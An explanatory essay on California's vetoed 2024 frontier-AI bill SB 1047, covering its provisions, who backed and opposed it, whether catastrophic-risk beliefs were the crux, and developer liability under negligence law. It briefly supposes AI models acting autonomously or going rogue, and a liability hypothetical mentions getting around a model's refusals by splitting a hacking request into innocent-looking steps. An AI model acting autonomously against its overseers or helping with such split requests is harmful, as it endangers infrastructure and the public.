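# California's SB 1047: how far the dispute was about AI risk and how far about regulatory design

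## What did SB 1047 propose, and who fought over it?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

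"Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT. A small number of companies, many in or near San Francisco, train them by running huge amounts of computation over huge amounts of data. Other state laws on AI at the time mostly dealt with what a finished system does to people. Colorado's addressed algorithmic discrimination, and Utah's addressed chatbots that consumers might mistake for humans. SB 1047 instead mainly regulated how a company develops a model, as Kohler (2024) explained in *All Eyes on Sacramento* for the Carnegie Endowment.

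### Eight months in Sacramento

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and for months almost nobody in the legislature voted against it. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, shows that three Senate committees approved it 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0 before the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. The bill then went to the Assembly, where the privacy committee backed it 8–0 in June, the judiciary committee 9–1 in July and the appropriations committee 11–3 in mid-August. The full Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting.

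Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it passed the bill the next day. The recorded vote was 30–9, whereas only one senator had voted no in May. (Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the result as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.) The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and ignored where people used them. The legislature did not vote on an override.

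Legislators amended the bill ten times. The last amendments, in August, dropped a planned regulatory division and narrowed the state's powers to act before any harm had occurred, producing the version that went to Newsom for a decision.

### Which models and which harms

If Newsom had signed the bill, a San Francisco company planning a new model in early 2026 would first have to find out whether the law applied. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a "covered model" as one whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and costs more than $100 million in computing, at average cloud prices on the day training starts. The company would make its own reasonable estimate of the cost. If it expected to use 2 × 10^26 operations and spend $150 million, the law would apply.

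A model would have had to pass both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, and the two would have diverged as computing prices changed. They coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If the price halved, 10^26 operations would cost only $50 million, and the law would cover only models trained with more than 2 × 10^26. The Government Operations Agency could have reset the operations threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis of an earlier draft, described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

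A developer could also have come under the bill by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Lesser changes produced a "derivative", a copy or modified version for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Plain copies and copies combined with other software also counted as derivatives. Oddly, the clause on fine-tuned derivatives mentions only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million falls outside both definitions, unless it is also combined with other software.

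Next the company has to know what it is guarding against. The bill's term was "critical harm", and it covered four kinds of event that a covered model or a derivative might cause or materially enable:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where the model either carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
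- death, injury or property loss on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill set no number for "mass casualties", but it excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook. The second was harm from a larger piece of software, if the model had not materially contributed to the harm. The third was harm unconnected with the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. The bill also did not cover deepfakes, biased hiring tools or lost jobs.

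### Before training starts

The company must meet many of its duties before the first training run. It needs cybersecurity that matches the risk and can deal with what the bill calls advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers with a lot of money and time. It must also be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which means halting the training, the model itself and every derivative under the company's control, but not copies on other people's machines. When shutting down a model, the company has to consider whether critical services such as a power grid have come to depend on it.

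The company then has to write a safety and security protocol, its plan for preventing critical harm. The protocol sets out the company's protections, how it will test whether the model is dangerous, when it would order a shutdown and how it can revise the plan. It also has to explain how the tests allow for what others might do later by fine-tuning the model, removing its safeguards or connecting it to new tools, and for the chance that someone uses it to make another dangerous model. The protocol has to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company followed it, and senior staff are responsible for making sure the company does.

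The bill held the whole plan to a standard of reasonable care, a term from ordinary negligence law that means the precautions a sensible person in the same position would take. The company would have had to consider industry best practice and guidance from federal bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the bill listed no approved tests, and the company could otherwise choose its own methods.

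The bill would have required the company to publish the protocol, redacting only what it must to protect trade secrets, confidential information or public safety. California's Attorney General would have received the same redacted copy and could have demanded the full one. The company would also have had to review the protocol every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

The bill also places duties on suppliers that rent out computing power. Operators of large computing clusters must record the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer who uses enough computing to train a covered model, and must be able to cut that customer off. A cluster counts as large if its theoretical peak is at least 10^20 operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, it would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

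### Release, and the year after

When training ends in the summer of 2026, the company assesses whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and records its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It adds safeguards and takes reasonable care to ensure that investigators could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that results, back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains, the company may not release the model or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. It could not, for example, have the model write its other software.

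No official has to approve the release. The company makes the judgement itself and reports it afterwards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in June that the bill set up no licensing regime, and this was still true of the final text.

If the release comes on 1 September 2026, the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, has to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General by 1 October. In it, the officer must assess the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the protocol will fail to prevent them even if everyone follows it. The officer must also explain how they verified compliance, including which documents they read. A new statement is due every year while the model is in use.

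The bill also required the company to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026 and give that auditor the unredacted files. The auditor would report any breaches and judge the company's internal controls, and the company would publish a redacted version of the report.

In March 2027 an intruder copies the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. The company has 72 hours from discovering the theft to tell the Attorney General. The same deadline applies to any other safety incident that demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm, even if nobody has been injured. Examples include a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, or the failure of important controls.

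Meanwhile, an engineer at the company thinks managers are playing down the danger. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the rules, it may not stop her from going to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punish her for doing so. She has the same protection if she reasonably believes that a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it is too small to be a covered model and the company has broken no law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers have these rights too. The company must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give complainants monthly updates on the investigation.

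If the company breaks the law, the Attorney General can sue it for damages, including punitive damages, or for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop. For the main safety duties, the court can impose fines only if the violation causes death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or amounts to an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, which for this company means $15 million and then $45 million. To decide whether the company took reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the company followed it, how the protocol compared with those of rivals building similar models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. No single factor is decisive. The company cannot use its contracts to shift liability to customers,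 and other laws, including negligence law, still apply.

The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the remaining two members. No member could have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated. By January 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency would have issued new computing thresholds, rules for auditors and guidance on preventing critical harm. The board would have had to approve each of these, but it would have had no say over individual models.

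The last large part of the bill was CalCompute, a plan for a public cloud computing cluster that would have widened access to computing for researchers and start-ups. It had little to do with the company in this story. The cluster would have been placed within the University of California if possible. A consortium of 14 people would have designed it, but only if the legislature set aside money in a budget.

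### Who was for it and who was against

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) listed its opponents as the Chamber of Progress (a technology trade group) and a coalition of other industry associations. Better-known opponents joined over the summer. By mid-July, they included three of the most prominent researchers in the field (Fortune, 2024). On 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. After the bill passed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Newsom to veto it.

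| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Anthropic (after amendments) | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| AI researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety) | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Andrew Ng (founder of Google Brain), Yann LeCun (then chief scientist at Meta) |
| Politicians | Scott Wiener; state senators Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern, his coauthors | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna (members of the US Congress); London Breed (then mayor of San Francisco) |
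| Business and investors | Elon Musk (founder of xAI) | Andreessen Horowitz, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress |
| Others | The three sponsors; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig | The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development |

Party explains very little of the disagreement over the bill, since every politician in the table is a Democrat, and so is Newsom. Professional standing explains no more. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the methods behind today's AI, but Hinton and Bengio supported the bill while LeCun opposed it.

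The table lists OpenAI as an opponent of SB 1047, although some papers wrongly list it as a supporter. OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter on 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, with the word "OPPOSE" in the subject line. Bloomberg Law reported the letter the same day in *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024), as did other outlets. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a study of policy in the EU, China and the United States, nevertheless includes OpenAI among the supporters. This is probably a careless mistake, since the same list gives Wiener's first name as Anthony and calls Pelosi a senator.

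### What would have changed their minds?

A list of supporters and opponents doesn't show what would have changed each person's mind. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, call a belief a crux if changing it would also change the person's conclusion. In their example, two friends disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake. One believes there are crocodiles in the water and the other believes there are none. If each would change their mind about swimming on learning they were wrong about the crocodiles, the crocodiles are a crux for both of them. The first friend may also complain at length that the water is cold, but the cold is not a crux for her if she would happily swim in a cold lake without crocodiles.

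People gave many reasons for and against SB 1047, but their positions may not have depended on all of them. A critic might say in every interview that they doubt AI could ever help anyone kill thousands of people. If they would still oppose the bill after conceding the point, perhaps because they think such matters belong to Congress, then their opposition doesn't depend on that doubt. Kohler, writing while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, identified three premises on which supporters and opponents disagreed: whether frontier models may pose catastrophic risk at all, whether the federal government would act well enough and soon enough, and whether another approach, such as regulating misuse, would work better. Which of these beliefs, or which others, did people's positions on the bill depend on?

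## How far did the two sides disagree about catastrophic risk?

Most of the well-known participants in the fight over SB 1047 backed the bill if they took catastrophic risk seriously and opposed it if they doubted the risk. This fits Fortune's observation in July 2024 that the fight looked, at first glance, like a clash between AI "doomers", who fear that AI threatens humanity, and "accelerationists", who want faster progress. But a few participants don't fit the pattern. Because some people who shared a belief about the risk ended up on opposite sides, that belief can't have settled the question by itself.

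The table sorts participants by what they said publicly about the risk and the bill. Three of them have not been mentioned yet: Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed weekly newsletter on AI; Dean Ball, then a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and frequent critic of AI companies.

| | Backed the bill | Opposed the bill |
|---|---|---|
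| Thought the risk serious, and perhaps near | Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig; around 120 current and former lab employees; Musk; Mowshowitz | OpenAI |
| Doubted it | Marcus (about extinction, but not about smaller catastrophes) | Lofgren, Ng, LeCun, Ball |

The people named here felt strongly enough to write letters, posts and op-eds. They are not a random sample, so the number of names in a box does not show how many researchers or Californians held that view. Most of the 48 Assembly members who voted for the bill left no public record of what they thought about AI catastrophe.

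### Supporters who expected danger within years

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned Newsom and the leaders of the legislature about the risks of AI on 7 August, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They conceded that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called them "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing and thought that some could emerge within years rather than decades. Although they gave no percentage, they predicted that rejecting the bill would look like an even clearer mistake within a year, once the next generation of models came out.

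Their argument also depended on the bill placing little burden on companies. They called it the bare minimum, a light-touch bill that left companies to assess their own risks. Someone who agreed about the danger but thought the bill burdensome could have declined to sign.

In September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement backing the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They also thought companies could feasibly test for such dangers. The signatories included Hinton, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Musk's company xAI. OpenAI,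 Google and Meta all opposed the bill, so many signatories were disagreeing with a current or former employer.

Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk called the bill "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass it because of the "risk to the public" from AI.

### An opponent that accepted the danger

OpenAI told Wiener in its August letter that it supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, especially the aim of developing and deploying frontier systems safely. In the letter, it treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as a real matter of national security and did not call the risks far-fetched. Because national security was at stake, it wanted federal agencies with the relevant expertise to handle them.

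What a company argues in a letter may differ from what its managers believe. A firm that simply disliked regulation would have had good reason to praise safety and ask for a different regulator. Ball considered this explanation of OpenAI's position in August 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, and rejected it. He thought OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether California was the right government to regulate AI.

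The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had observed that both companies seemed to expect very powerful AI quite soon, yet came out on different sides of the bill. Anthropic, after winning some of the changes it had asked for, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If the two companies did share a forecast, it can't explain why they disagreed.

Nathan Calvin, who worked on the bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave another example on the same podcast. He described the position of Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who campaigned against the bill. As Calvin understood him, Howard thought that open-source AI was the best defence even if the risk was real. Calvin found this hard to believe for biological weapons. But if Calvin described this view correctly, persuading Howard that AI was dangerous would not have won his support for the bill.

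### Opponents who thought the danger speculative

The best-known statement of doubt from a politician is a letter to Wiener from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Writing on the same day that the four professors wrote to Newsom, she said the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored already demonstrable harms, such as discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties or the creation of weapons.

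The bill covered harms far short of human extinction, so "existential" was the wrong word for them. A cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would have counted as a critical harm, and someone who dismissed extinction as science fiction would still have to decide what to do about that risk. Lofgren's complaint about evidence is stronger, because it applies to these smaller disasters too.

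She also objected to the bill's effects on open models and on California's economy, and she conceded that the dangers of releasing powerful models openly might justify the precautions. "But current evidence suggests otherwise," she added. On that point at least, she seems to have been open to changing her mind if better evidence appeared.

The August amendments didn't satisfy Lofgren. In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, she and Anna Eshoo, another Californian member of Congress, praised the improvements but still found no "sound evidentiary basis" for the bill's main functions (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They complained that it focused on "speculative misuse" when scams and fake pornography were already hurting people. They also argued that the law would hardly slow down anybody building a weapon, because Californians could download dangerous models released by developers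 in other states. That objection would hold even if the danger were real. They preferred federal control of the physical tools needed to make a weapon.

Andrew Ng doubted the risk more bluntly. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), his letter to readers after the veto, he wanted regulation to rest on "science, not science-fiction", and wrote that people had come to use the term "AI safety" for speculative risks with little scientific basis. Yann LeCun wrote of "the illusion of 'existential risks'", as quoted in The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*. VentureBeat reported that when Hinton endorsed the employees' statement, LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, because they were inexperienced and overestimated how fast their employers could move.

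Both men also had objections that didn't depend on the size of the risk. Ng thought the law should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology, and LeCun warned in The Nation (2024) that AI start-ups "will just die" without open-source models. Neither said whether he would drop these objections if he learned that a model could help kill thousands of people. We therefore can't tell from their place in the table whether doubt about the risk led to their opposition or was one more argument for a position they already held.

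Some opponents don't fit in the table. In a 2024 op-ed for Fortune, Fei-Fei Li objected to the bill's shutdown requirement and its effect on university research, and someone could make those objections whatever they believed about catastrophic risk. Brookings traced much of the discussion behind the final text to genuine disagreements about regulation, such as whether to regulate the development of models or their use. This is evidence against treating the dispute as a proxy for disagreement about catastrophic risk.

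### Were there doubtful supporters?

In a 2023 interview published by CGTN as *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, Gary Marcus said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk", at least for the time being, because he found the scenarios too vague. A year later, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, he still defended the bill and wanted it to be stronger. Most of his reasons would apply to any industry. He argued that makers of cars and aircraft are held responsible for the harm they cause, that explosives are regulated, and that the AI companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models.

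Marcus is hard to classify, though. He has also written that extinction may be "vanishingly unlikely" but that an incident that kills one per cent of the population seems a lot more likely to him. One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people, far more than the bill required for a harm to count as critical, so he was worried about catastrophic risk as the bill defined it.

Other supporters may have had little interest in catastrophe either way. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that SB 1047 had essentially nothing to do with what Hollywood cares about. He attributed the film industry's support to other frustrations with generative AI. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, backed it because it wanted CalCompute and a wider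 sharing of AI's benefits. Having these other reasons doesn't mean that either group thought catastrophe unlikely.

Almost everyone who argued prominently for the bill thought that some kind of AI catastrophe was a serious possibility, while its opponents included both believers and doubters. This suggests that few people campaigned for the bill unless they were worried about catastrophe, but that worry alone was not enough to make someone campaign for it. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who think AI catastrophe very unlikely have little reason to spend a summer promoting a bill against it, even if they would happily have voted for it.

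### What Ball told Mowshowitz

The best evidence that risk was the crux is an opponent's account of his own reasoning. When Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, Ball attacked it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and Mowshowitz criticised the attack. Ball began his reply there, *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, by saying that they disagreed profoundly about existential risk and probably about the nature of intelligence. He wrote, "That global disagreement animates our local disagreement on SB 1047."

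Ball traced his own position to a deeper belief, which is rarer in political arguments than claiming to know an opponent's hidden motives, as people often do. He had nothing obvious to gain by it, and he was consistent. In an April email, posted as Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he attributed the bill to a small group who see the spread of AI as an existential threat, and called parts of it "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

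But Ball then set the global disagreement aside, since he didn't expect either of them to persuade the other, and the rest of his reply is about the text of the bill. They disagreed about whether it would come to cover start-ups. Mowshowitz thought that only a handful of companies, such as Meta and the French firm Mistral, might have to worry. Ball replied that Mistral was a start-up less than a year old, and that models as good as GPT-4 would become common. He also quoted the clause that imposed duties before training. He read the bill to mean that a developer who wrongly declared a model safe would go to prison for perjury, although he admitted that perjury usually requires knowing that a statement is false.

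Several of these quarrels stemmed from a disagreement about how officials would enforce the law. Mowshowitz thought it absurd to assume that the state would enforce every line to the letter. Ball thought laws should be read as written, and he distrusted the discretion that a softer reading would give regulators. Neither view has anything to do with AI. Ball also supported some regulation of the field, and had just written an article in favour of reporting requirements for frontier models.

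The legislature later removed the threat of perjury and scrapped the planned new regulator. By August, on The Cognitive Revolution, Ball called the bill "very much improved" but still opposed it. Labenz asked whether he would accept the bill's risks if he were more confident that very powerful AI was coming by 2027. Ball answered that the pace of progress was "the fundamental question" for him, specifically whether AI would keep making massive leaps every 18 to 24 months for at least six more years. He ranked this above the other complaints he had spent much of the episode on, including that the agency in charge mostly runs the state's back office and that Texas would not put up with rules from Sacramento.

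### Likelihood, timing and proof

The question "Do you believe in catastrophic risk?" combines three questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could come, and how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Ball distinguished between them when he later described his own views.

In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ball put the odds of an AI going rogue and attacking humanity at "quite low". He reasoned that an AI that wanted power would find it easier to gain it by creating wealth, as a business does, than by waging war. But he took the risk of deliberate misuse seriously, and mocked the idea that holding the terrorist liable for a pandemic was enough. SB 1047 covered both kinds of disaster, so a single figure for how worried Ball was would hide the difference between his views on them.

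Ball's sense of timing changed quickly. About a month after the August amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and Ball concluded that superhuman coding and mathematics were "well within sight". By the time of the interview he supported SB 53, the narrower bill that followed, although he still thought a rogue AI improbable. This is some evidence that timing mattered more to him than likelihood, but the bill had also changed, and Ball also credited a better mutual understanding with people in AI safety. LeCun's complaint about the lab employees was also partly about timing, because he thought they underestimated how hard the next steps would be.

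Ball demanded a high standard of proof. He was willing to bet on his predictions in financial markets, but he didn't think being 60 or 70 per cent confident in them was enough to recommend policies that affect many people. He feared that an early law would be hard to undo. Rules that discouraged open models, for example, might leave a few enormous companies in control of the technology, when open models could have been the best check on their power. He said open models might also turn out to be terrible, and he thought nobody knew enough yet to take big steps.

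In August 2024, Calvin replied that waiting had risks too. If lawmakers did nothing until AI frightened them, he said, a handful of national security officials would write the rules in a hurry, and the result would look more like the Patriot Act than like a bill that people online had spent months correcting. Ball agreed that this was the major trade-off of his approach, but he thought Congress would act if models spent three years doing terrifying things, and he wanted to see more evidence first.

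Calvin also said that people could support the bill without holding any particular forecast about AI. He argued that a pause on AI development would only make sense under a very specific view of the technology, but that testing, published safety plans and whistleblower protection would be worth having across many possible futures. If the severe risks never appeared, he said, nobody would be liable for them. Ball disagreed about liability. He imagined a cyberattack in which investigators knew that somebody had used a chatbot but not how. An ambitious prosecutor would sue anyway, and a single judge's confused ruling would become the national standard. Ball thought this could happen even if AI progress stalled.

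### How much evidence does a law need?

Academics were having the same argument that summer. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a forecaster can back up a probability only by counting similar past cases, as a car insurer does, by using a well-tested theory, or by relying on personal judgement. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They argued that extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, which leaves personal judgement.

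Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The 75th percentile of the experts' estimates was at least 100 times the 25th percentile of the forecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such estimates. Even the people who use these numbers may not mean them literally. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people in an AI lab can use a 10 per cent chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

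Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that by this standard a great many existing laws would have to be repealed. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He recommended the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. On that basis, he considered SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

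Maximin still depends partly on probabilities. Tokson applies it only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", since otherwise it would justify a law against alien invasion, and Ng and LeCun disputed that the risk from AI was nontrivial. Maximin also favors regulation only if the worst outcome of regulating is better than the worst outcome of not regulating. Ball's nightmare, in which early rules give a few companies control of the future, is a worst case for regulation.

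Many opponents asked for evidence without saying how much would be enough. Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues gathered 228 signatures for a veto in *Open Letter* and wanted regulation to meet a "quality bar of being grounded in evidence". Lofgren welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that a framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". A later California State Assembly committee analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, a study led by Bengio, on the difficulty with this: measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump suddenly.

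AI models have since become much more capable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, has reported fast-rising cyber capabilities. The evidence on biology is less direct. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. That decision doesn't show how much the model would help someone make such a weapon.

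At least for cyberattacks, Lofgren's phrase "little scientific evidence" is no longer a fair description. She was writing about evidence of harm, and a model's success in a cybersecurity test does not show that it has harmed anyone. But the bill would have required developers to test what a model could do before anyone was hurt, and evidence of capability is the relevant evidence for that purpose.

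### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how people can agree about the risk and disagree about the law. Suppose that p is the chance of a catastrophe over some period, r is the share of that chance that the law would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the law over the same period. Someone who cares only about expected costs and benefits should back the law if

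p × r × L > C.

Let the loss be $100 billion. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Share the law averts (r) | Expected benefit | Cost of the law (C) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2% | 10% | $200 million | $100 million | Support |
| Ben | 2% | 2% | $40 million | $100 million | Oppose |
| Carla | 0.1% | 10% | $10 million | $100 million | Oppose |
| Dev | 0.1% | 10% | $10 million | $5 million | Support |

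Alice and Ben think the danger is the same size. Ben opposes the law because he thinks it would do little good. Lofgren and Eshoo made a similar argument when they said that weapon-makers could get their models from outside California. Carla thinks the danger is 20 times smaller than Ben does, and she also opposes the law. Dev agrees with Carla about the danger but supports the law because he thinks it would impose very little burden. Marcus doubted that AI would cause extinction, and he might have taken Dev's position if he had also doubted that it would cause smaller catastrophes.

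Different people have different cruxes. Carla would switch sides if her estimate of p rose above 1 per cent, so the size of the risk is a crux for her. Ben's estimate would have to reach 5 per cent, and he might change his mind sooner if somebody showed him that safety testing works.

Disagreements about probabilities near Carla's threshold of 1 per cent are hard to settle from forecasters' track records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who gets every probability right, except that he never gives one below 1 per cent. With a standard scoring method, one would have to check on the order of a hundred million of his forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the flaw. If he told Carla that the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent when it was really 0.1 per cent, he could persuade her to support a law that costs ten times what it is worth.

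If the catastrophe is extinction, and the loss is $100 trillion instead of $100 billion, a law that costs $100 million and still averts a tenth of the risk breaks even when the chance of extinction is one in 100,000. Almost any worry about extinction would then be enough to justify the law, which helps to explain why opponents worked so hard to argue that extinction was science fiction.

The model treats p, r and C as separate, but in real arguments they move together. Bengio and colleagues held that companies which thought the risks fictional should have no trouble accepting responsibility for them, which amounts to saying that C is small when p is small. Ball's story about the prosecutor implies the opposite. He also thought that if human-level AI was a few years away, SB 1047 was "profoundly not the long term governance strategy", so a higher p might come with a lower r. Suppose Carla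 reads about a new model and raises her estimate of the danger from 0.1 to 2 per cent, but also decides that an AI this powerful would defeat most of the precautions in the law, and cuts r from 10 to 1 per cent. Her estimate of the danger is 20 times higher, but the expected benefit of the law has only doubled, to $20 million, and she still opposes it.

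## Who should answer for harm, and should the state act before it happens?

Even without SB 1047, people harmed by an AI model could sue its developer. The bill's supporters and opponents disagreed about what it would add to existing law, and about whether the state should be able to punish a careless company before anyone got hurt.

### Suing a developer under existing law

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted in its analysis of the bill. The rule covers companies and has no exception for software. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates.

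The San Francisco company from the first section spent $150 million on computing to train its model. Suppose that in June 2027 a criminal gang gets precise instructions from the model and attacks the power grid. The attack destroys $520 million worth of transformers and other property, and businesses whose own property is unharmed lose another $80 million in sales, for a total of $600 million. Nobody is injured. The company's safety protocol turns out to have been weak. The company had checked that the model refused blunt requests for help with hacking but, unlike all of its rivals, had not tested whether a user could get the same help by splitting the job into innocent-looking steps.

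The company would probably first deny owing the electricity utility any duty. California courts presume that everyone must take ordinary care not to injure others, but they don't generally expect people to protect strangers from criminals. The utility would answer that the company did more than stand by, since it built the model and sold the gang access to it. Judges weigh several factors, including how foreseeable the harm was, and a company that tests its model for hacking skills would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a hacking attack. Even so, the court's ruling would be uncertain.

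On breach, suppose that the missing tests would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of such an attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, saving an expected $3 million. A sensible company would therefore have run them. Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in 1947. Alice and Ben made the same comparison for the whole law in the previous section.

Causation may be harder to prove. If the gang could have got the same help from another company's model, or knew enough to plan the attack alone, the missing tests made no difference.

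But the gang's crime doesn't automatically excuse the company. In 1975 the California Supreme Court held a Los Angeles radio station liable for a driver's death. The station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him forced the driver off the highway. Their bad driving didn't excuse the station, because bad driving was what made the contest dangerous. Courts can apply the same reasoning to crimes. Anthropic (2024) made a related argument in its July letter on the bill. It thought courts would rightly refuse to blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on one of its laptops, since the manufacturer couldn't realistically have prevented it. But developers can in principle train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought they had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures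 against it.

Even if the utility wins, some of the victims will probably get nothing. Courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The businesses that lost $80 million in sales would face the same obstacle. The $520 million is physical damage, so this rule doesn't stop the owners from recovering it. The gang is unlikely to pay, and California law lets an owner collect the whole cost of damaged property from any one of the wrongdoers, so the company might owe all of it.

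### What did the bill add?

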